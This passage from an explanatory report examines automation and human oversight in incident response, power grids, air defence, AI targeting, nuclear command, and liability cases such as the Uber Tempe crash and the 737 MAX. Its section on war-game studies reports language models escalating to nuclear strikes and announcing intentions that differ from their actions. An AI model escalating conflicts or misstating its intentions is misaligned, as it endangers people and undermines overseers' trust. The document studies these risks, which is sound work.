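Reports from computing are more concrete but no better controlled. J. Paul Reed, who manages incidents at the financial company Chime, retells accounts from industry colleagues in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk published in 2026. In one, a service written in the programming language Go mishandled an unusual case, and the engineers asked an AI to copy the missing feature from an older Java version. They did not know Go well enough to review the result properly, and nobody had asked the AI for tests. The new code caused a second incident. Reed estimates that using AI made the original incident last two to three times as long, but says he cannot prove it.

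The team in this case lacked knowledge for reasons unrelated to AI. The engineer who wrote the service had left long before, and the team had never learned Go. But AI let them act without that knowledge, when they might otherwise have called someone who had it. Reed advises engineers to tell the person coordinating an incident when they use AI, so that the coordinator can find an expert.

### Learning a job that the machine already does

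The reassuring results on hand-flying apply to pilots who learned to fly thoroughly before relying on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce that early training. The Polish doctors had also learned to find adenomas without AI. Both studies are therefore weak evidence about people who never learned to do the task without automation.

New grid operators currently learn much of the job by doing it. One of Svensson's interviewees said this works because staff still make the decisions themselves, and expected a greater need for separate training once computers make most of them. A beginner who corrects a slightly low voltage learns how the grid responds, and needs that knowledge later when the voltage is dangerously low. Practitioners quoted in InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) similarly argue that if AI resolves routine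 computing incidents, engineers may meet their first serious one with less experience than their predecessors had.

AI could also help beginners learn, for instance by explaining an old incident step by step or answering questions that a busy colleague would not. Okumura's results are a mild reason not to rely on this, because the doctors who improved were those who already performed well. People may learn more from being shown the answer when they already know enough to see why it is right.

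### Can simulators replace real practice?

Simulators work best for emergencies that operators know about but seldom experience. Few grid operators ever restart a national grid, with or without automation, so a simulator can give them more practice than a whole career would. Automation has taken away little real experience of such events.

Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. To prepare operators for faults that nobody has imagined, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not.

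Training that repeats a few familiar faults may achieve little. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, yet they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers too few kinds of failure.

Some practice can happen on the job, if employers allow it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on normal flights because they fear the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations. An operator who expects a reprimand for a slightly clumsy manual switching sequence will leave the software on. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control every shift, which makes sense when the process is calm and an error is easy to correct.

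### Which skills are worth keeping?

Nobody needs to practise clearing a lightning fault by hand, because no person could do it in time. Bainbridge accepted that people cannot handle failures that develop within seconds, and argued that if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower emergencies, a skill is worth keeping if the automation could plausibly fail and a person would still have the time and equipment to act.

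In Casner's navigation test, the pilots' main weakness was keeping track of the aircraft's position and the next step, which they would need to do with almost any equipment. An airline might reasonably decide that its pilots no longer need to navigate by radio beacon, but it could easily cut their practice in this underlying skill too. Dropping the old procedure is safe only if they practise the skill in some other way.

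### Do better machines make the problem disappear?

If automation fails less often, people have to take over less often, and this can outweigh the loss of skill. Let N be the number of takeovers in a period and m the share that people handle badly. The number of botched takeovers is then

B = N × m

The share m of takeovers that operators botch cannot exceed 100 percent. If they now botch 20 percent, losing all their skill would multiply that share by five at most. A machine that cuts the number of takeovers by more than a factor of five would therefore reduce the number of botched takeovers even if operators lost all their skill. The figures below are invented.

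| Situation | Takeovers | Share botched | Botched takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's automation | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Better automation, skills maintained | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Better automation, skills fade | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Better automation, skills gone | 10 | 100% | 10 |

This is a strong argument for automating the response to routine faults with limited consequences. Training can still be worthwhile, because maintaining operators' skills prevents four to eight of the remaining ten failures in this example.

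The argument weakens if failure does more harm in the remaining takeovers than in the ones the machine eliminated. Ten failed attempts to stop a regional blackout could easily do more damage than 20 failed attempts to reroute power around one line. The argument fails altogether if something disables the automation everywhere at once, because its good record on ordinary faults then offers no protection.

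Ukraine had such a case on a small scale in December 2015, when attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that operators needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. They could do this because the distributors still had breakers that worked manually and people who knew how to operate them.

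## What has automation done in air and missile defence?

Automation lets air-defence crews stop missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to engage by hand, but it also contributed to American crews shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The software in those cases followed fixed rules. Militaries have since used AI mainly for decision support, where software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions and a person formally makes the decision. There is much less public evidence on how well these AI tools work, and some of it comes only from simulations.

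### Fire or wait?

An air-defence crew sees an approaching object as a track, a symbol on a screen with a measured position, speed and height. The crew has seconds or minutes to classify the object and decide whether to fire. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft and receives a code from a device on board. An aircraft that does not return the correct code may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft whose device has failed. Enemies also try to deceive the crew, for instance by launching decoys or flying along routes that airliners use.

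Both errors can kill. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, M the harm if the crew lets a real attack through, and F the harm if it fires at a friend. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, so p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missile would kill 30 soldiers and a friendly aircraft carries two people. The threshold is then 2 / 32, or about 6 percent, so the crew should fire even at an object that is probably friendly. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 91 percent. The calculation assumes the crew must choose now. If they can wait ten seconds and learn more, waiting may be better even when p is above the threshold.

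### The Tornado

The Patriot is an American system that uses a radar and guided missiles against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence,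 killing both airmen.

The classification rules were very broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's speed and path fitted the rules. Its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider airspace.

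The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

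### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The two main public accounts disagree about how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. The other account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley writes that commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so they could take a second look before anything fired.

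| | Central Command's summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the screens showed | The F/A-18, which two batteries and a command centre all mistook for a missile | A missile that did not exist, produced by radar interference |
| The order | Launch two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
| Why a missile left the launcher | The command centre meant to fire | The batteries were in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready fired them |
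| Why it hit the F/A-18 | The crews had aimed at it | The missile's own seeker found no target except the aircraft |

Without the full investigation, it is hard to choose between them. Hawley had access to army investigators and knew the system well, but wrote 14 years later. Part of his account is supported by an article in The Register, reposted by the AI Incident Database, which describes Patriot crews seeing false missile tracks during the same campaign.

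If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because it depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in. The officer who gave the order wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but in effect gave them permission to fire. In Central Command's account, the weakness was that each battery's report made the others "increasingly confident", although similar radars with similar software could easily share an error.

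### What the reviews blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The board blamed the attacks on friendly aircraft on three shortfalls:

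- The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, which did not come.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major fighting. The Patriot shot down two aircraft, roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 targets were friendly. For the same reason, most alarms are false when real faults are rare. The board noted that many batteries could observe each flight, which created millions of chances for error. An accuracy that would be excellent in most work was therefore too low.

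The board recommended more operator control. Hawley agrees that the automatic mode was a poor fit, and traces it to Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly flies. When the army introduced the Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the army became too confident.

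But Hawley emphasises the people more than the software. After 1991 the army shortened training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews, who learned rote drills. Hawley concludes that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in practice fully automated. Even good training may not be enough, because people are bad at staying alert through long quiet periods. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

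The army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script. He had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account is not purely hindsight. But because his warnings went unheeded, he may be inclined to see the accidents as confirming them.

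### When the screen was right and when it was wrong

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, came to believe it was a fighter descending to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the captain had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

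Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. An operator had reported a military IFF code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground at the airport that Flight 655 had just left. Crew members then read later information as confirming an attack. The ship's data was sound, but its main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to work this out by comparing successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle, which left room for a frightened crew to make a mistake.

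Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch and then four more. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Moscow feared retaliation (Scharre, 2018, *Army of None*). Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

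The Petrov case doesn't prove that a human must stay in the loop, and the Vincennes case doesn't prove that humans are the weak point, although people often cite them as proof. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. Since nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or Russia, an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right every time. Petrov also had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real.

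The Vincennes crew had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 the American frigate Stark held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached in the same waters, and two missiles killed 37 of its sailors. Someone who studied only the Stark attack would conclude that crews should fire sooner, which is the opposite of the lesson from Flight 655. Comparing people with software would also require records of incidents that ended without harm, including those in which crews correctly left friendly aircraft alone. Armed forces rarely publish such records.

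### AI in real targeting

Armed forces have confirmed that AI helps them find targets, but they have published little about its error rates. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that algorithms had helped identify targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said that people checked the results, and that in an exercise, an AI tool that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon had often done worse than people.

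Israel's army has confirmed using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to propose targets in Gaza. Claims about a second system, Lavender, are disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and that reviewers sometimes spent 20 seconds on each one. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval was little more than a formality, as experiments on automation bias give reason to fear. No independent inquiry has had access to the records that could settle the dispute.

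The United States has gone further in 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon pushed to deploy AI-powered systems in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools were helping staff sift large amounts of data in seconds during the war with Iran, and that people made the final decisions about what to shoot. This is good evidence that the tools were in use, but it does not show how carefully people checked their output.

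Critics have asked whether AI contributed to the strike that hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of that war. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had blamed outdated targeting data. Outdated data can mislead staff with or without AI, and no inquiry has publicly named AI as the cause. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned more generally that targeting may now move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

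Much less is public about AI in air defence itself. Ukraine has put up thousands of microphones that pick up the sound of attack drones, and a central computer turns the signals into tracks for mobile gun crews. Senior American officers have praised the network. Its software helps detect drones and the crews do the shooting, so it is more like the advisory tools in power grids than a Patriot in automatic mode.

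### Language models in simulated crises

A targeting tool deals with one object at a time, but researchers have also tested what language models would do if leaders consulted them about a whole crisis or let them manage it.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started most of this work. In each run, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from opening talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers weighted each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing to 60 for nuclear attack, and added up the weights. All five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes, most often with a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid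 harm.

All five models are long out of date. The scores also depend on the chosen weights, under which one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing. No people played the same game, so the study could not show whether the models were more aggressive than a human government would be.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, using 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to its choices. This is a reason to doubt that models simulate people well, but it is weaker evidence about whether they give good advice.

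The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) had seven models choose responses to 400 scenarios written by experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open models, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. A government's choice of supplier could therefore unintentionally affect the advice it gets.

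In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing badly, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

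That last result deserves attention because deadlines are normal in real crises. But the study covered only 21 games, all under one set of rules, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. The models played leaders in a contest they were supposed to win, whereas a model used as an adviser would normally answer to someone who fears the consequences. A model may also treat a fictional nuclear strike as a move in a game. Payne's study cannot show whether the same model would recommend a strike to an official who described a real emergency.

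How much a large language model escalates in a war game seems to depend heavily on its instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated an earlier war game with two changes that a user could make without technical skills, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result suggests that escalation is not a fixed trait of the models, but it is less reassuring about a hurried headquarters where nobody has thought about how to word the instructions.

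### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and had its last known update in January 2023. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

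The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible, and that judgment can mean broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who switches on an automatic gun because missiles are approaching has exercised judgment in this sense. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft identification study and presented the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the update "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

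The directive instead requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and it requires realistic testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that operators need enough training to understand the system's limits, and a display that is "readily understandable to trained operators". The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked adequate training and, in the Defense Science Board's view, suitable displays. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target objects, not people. A Patriot-like defence can qualify for this exemption, so the weapons with the longest record of automatic firing may get less scrutiny than novel ones.

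Decision-support software, which only recommends targets to a person, is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, however rarely the person disagrees. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update but also sees the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a serious gap.

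On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon had not published a new version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how a quick rewrite would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from AI recommendations. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded system into such an incident so that allies would close their bases to American forces.

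The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the rule's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A future Pentagon could then not quietly drop the phrase, but it would remain as flexible as before. A more detailed draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require that operators be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

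The US military is expanding its use of autonomous systems. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It would bring together the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Who controls nuclear weapons?

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

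The American wording of 2022 is broader than the agreement with China because it includes informing the president, and Petrov's job was to inform. A government could keep its promise that a person decides and still let AI produce the warning, leaving that person a few minutes to act on it. If the warning is wrong and nobody in Petrov's position examines it, human control of the final decision may not help much.

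The status of the broader American commitment is now less clear. Guidance issued with a 2024 Biden memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those steps. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex. A December 2024 defence law still makes it national policy to require positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. There is no sign that the United States plans to automate a launch, but the explicit rule about informing the president may have lapsed.

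### Does waiting for approval cost lives?

The case against requiring approval for every shot is strong when many weapons arrive at once. If 24 drones and missiles come within range over two minutes, and an officer needs 15 seconds to check each one, the officer can approve only eight shots and the other 16 weapons get through. Adding officers helps only if they can divide up the targets without confusion. Cheap drones make such attacks easier to mount than they were in 2003, and an enemy who knows that each shot needs approval can send more weapons than the officers can check.

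Even Hawley, who has criticised the Patriot's automation for decades, accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires it. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

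But the need for speed in a mass attack does not justify automatic fire on an ordinary day. In 2003 the Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while thousands of friendly aircraft flew past. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and using more of it would probably have saved two lives. A commander can authorise automatic fire for a particular raid, area and type of target, then return to approving each shot when the raid ends. A ballistic missile falling from the edge of space looks very different from an aircraft, so firing automatically at that kind of track carries less risk than doing so at anything that resembles an anti-radiation missile. Reliable IFF and protected return routes for aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended, reduce errors without slowing anyone down.

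This compromise relies on a commander noticing when conditions have changed and on software that can treat different targets differently. The Patriot of 2003 supported neither well, because its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to intervene. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by ARI, an American advocacy group that favours AI regulation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field. It therefore recommends that the military certify the design choices that affect oversight before awarding a contract, when changing them is still cheap.

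## Who answers for harm done by an automated response?

Several people and organisations usually answer for the harm in different ways, and the one that pays is often not the one at fault. If a supplier's software helps cause a blackout, the electricity company may compensate its customers and discipline an operator while nobody can explain what the software did. An accountability gap can therefore remain after someone has paid or taken the blame.

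### Four questions about one blackout

Who caused the harm, who is to blame, who must pay and who must explain are separate questions. In a hypothetical case, a utility buys an AI agent that plans how to relieve overloaded lines, and an operator must approve each plan. During one overload, the agent uses a network map that is a week out of date because the maintenance department is behind with its updates. It proposes opening a breaker that now carries a town's only supply. The operator approves the plan after 20 seconds because managers expect an answer within 30. The town loses power for six hours, at a cost of $50 million.

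| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The agent's plan, the old map and the operator's approval all contributed |
| Who is to blame? | Mainly the managers, who knew the maps were late and still set a 30-second limit |
| Who must pay? | The utility compensates its customers; the supplier owes it at most a year's fee under their contract |
| Who must explain? | The utility, to its regulator, although only the supplier can see what the agent read |

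The operator helped cause the blackout, but few people would put most of the blame on someone who had 30 seconds to check a plan against a wrong map. Having to pay for harm doesn't prove fault either, since the law sometimes makes the owner of a dangerous activity pay even if the owner was careful.

### Can a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that blame requires control and foresight. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and an operator who ignores the manual can foresee trouble. A learning machine gets its behaviour from experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it or deserves blame for the result. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

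Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong targets, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

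Both arguments seem to demand too much foresight. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness that needs only a probability. A party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose the utility could have checked its maps for $100,000 a year, and the chance of a $50 million blackout without the check was 1 in 100 a year. The expected loss was $500,000, so skipping the check was careless, even though nobody could have predicted which breaker the agent would choose. Courts seldom do this calculation literally, but they do ask what a reasonable party would have done about a known kind of risk.

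Part of Matthias's problem remains, because the probability of a learned model's rare failures may be unknown. A company that installs a model without knowing that probability, when a failure could black out a region, may be careless for that reason alone. But if the supplier and the utility tested thoroughly and took every sensible precaution, a failure that still happens might be nobody's fault.

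Some philosophers doubt that automation creates a special problem of responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. For example, a regulator can demand reasons and improvements from a utility without proving that anyone could have predicted the failure. This is a good answer to who must explain the failure, but a less convincing reason to punish anyone for it.

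Peter Königs's *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) asks when exactly these gaps arise and why they would be so harmful. A utility that has to pay for blackouts seems to have a reason to prevent them whether or not anyone is to blame, at least while the payments are large enough. Payment alone may not satisfy bereaved families, who often also want somebody to admit wrongdoing.

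A company could also assign responsibility in advance by naming a manager who will answer for the agent. This works well if answering for it means paying compensation or explaining what happened. Blaming the manager is fair only if they can restrict the agent or switch it off.

Organisations can also bear responsibility. A flight plan stopped British air traffic control because one team had left out the logic for duplicate waypoints and other people's tests had missed the omission. It therefore made more sense to hold the organisations responsible than any one employee. Companies can pay more than individuals, and they can change their procedures. But a court cannot imprison a company, and shareholders who knew nothing may end up paying for a fine.

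Learned models seem to worsen the existing problem of deciding who is responsible. Investigators of the flight-plan failure could find the missing logic and compare it with the design document. With a learned model, there may be no such line of code to find, and so no obvious person who should have written it.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an accident can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, quotes Elish's point that this "protects the integrity of the technological system" at that person's expense, and applies the idea to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of Air France 447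 and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

Elish is also sceptical of the promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. Shared control complicates accountability in practice, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. An operator who must approve 50 switching steps in a few minutes has no time to use their formal authority over each one.

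The idea comes from case studies, which can show that blame is sometimes misplaced but not how often. It is also easy to apply too broadly. Some operators are careless, so a fair test has to establish what the operator could have done.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's software, which used machine learning, was driving. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records, and the table uses the times in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

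| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle; it later switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back the brakes for one second without alerting Vasquez |
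| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The one-second delay ends |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never identified her as crossing the car's path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally met people crossing this way.

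Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and would not do so merely to soften it. The cost of this choice is easy to estimate. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 19.7 metres per second and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed itself, would have reduced the impact speed to

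√(19.7² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 9 metres per second

or about 20 miles per hour, which pedestrians usually survive. This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, whereas Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, although it had also improved the software by then.

Uber had removed other safeguards too. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings.

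Vasquez could still have acted, however. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and phone records show that she was streaming a video throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Vasquez did not need to respond instantly, but she did need to be watching the road.

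The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame, and American law bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A court deciding who pays may therefore have to do so without the best explanation of the accident.

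Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In March 2019 Polk, the prosecutor for a neighbouring county, decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Polk's office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber before. The decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, though investigators had already disclosed that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

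Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Vasquez had real control and failed to use it, so some of the blame was fair. But the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had relied mainly on one person to catch them. Uber's managers had months to reconsider their decisions, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

### The 737 MAX

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, Boeing admitted responsibility and paid, and the only employee who stood trial was acquitted. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed fixed rules, lowering the nose when a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

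Like Uber, Boeing relied on a person to react quickly to a failure that its own design made hard to catch. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem within about four seconds and switch off the motor that moves the tail, but it had left MCAS out of their manual. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

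The table follows the criminal case, mostly from the appeals court's ruling in Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The Justice Department charges Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees misled the regulator about MCAS. Boeing admits responsibility, and the department agrees to postpone prosecution if the company meets certain conditions |
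| March 2022 | A jury acquits Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot and the only employee to stand trial |
| May 2024 | The department says Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud |
| May 2025 | The department agrees not to prosecute if Boeing pays or invests $1.1 billion |
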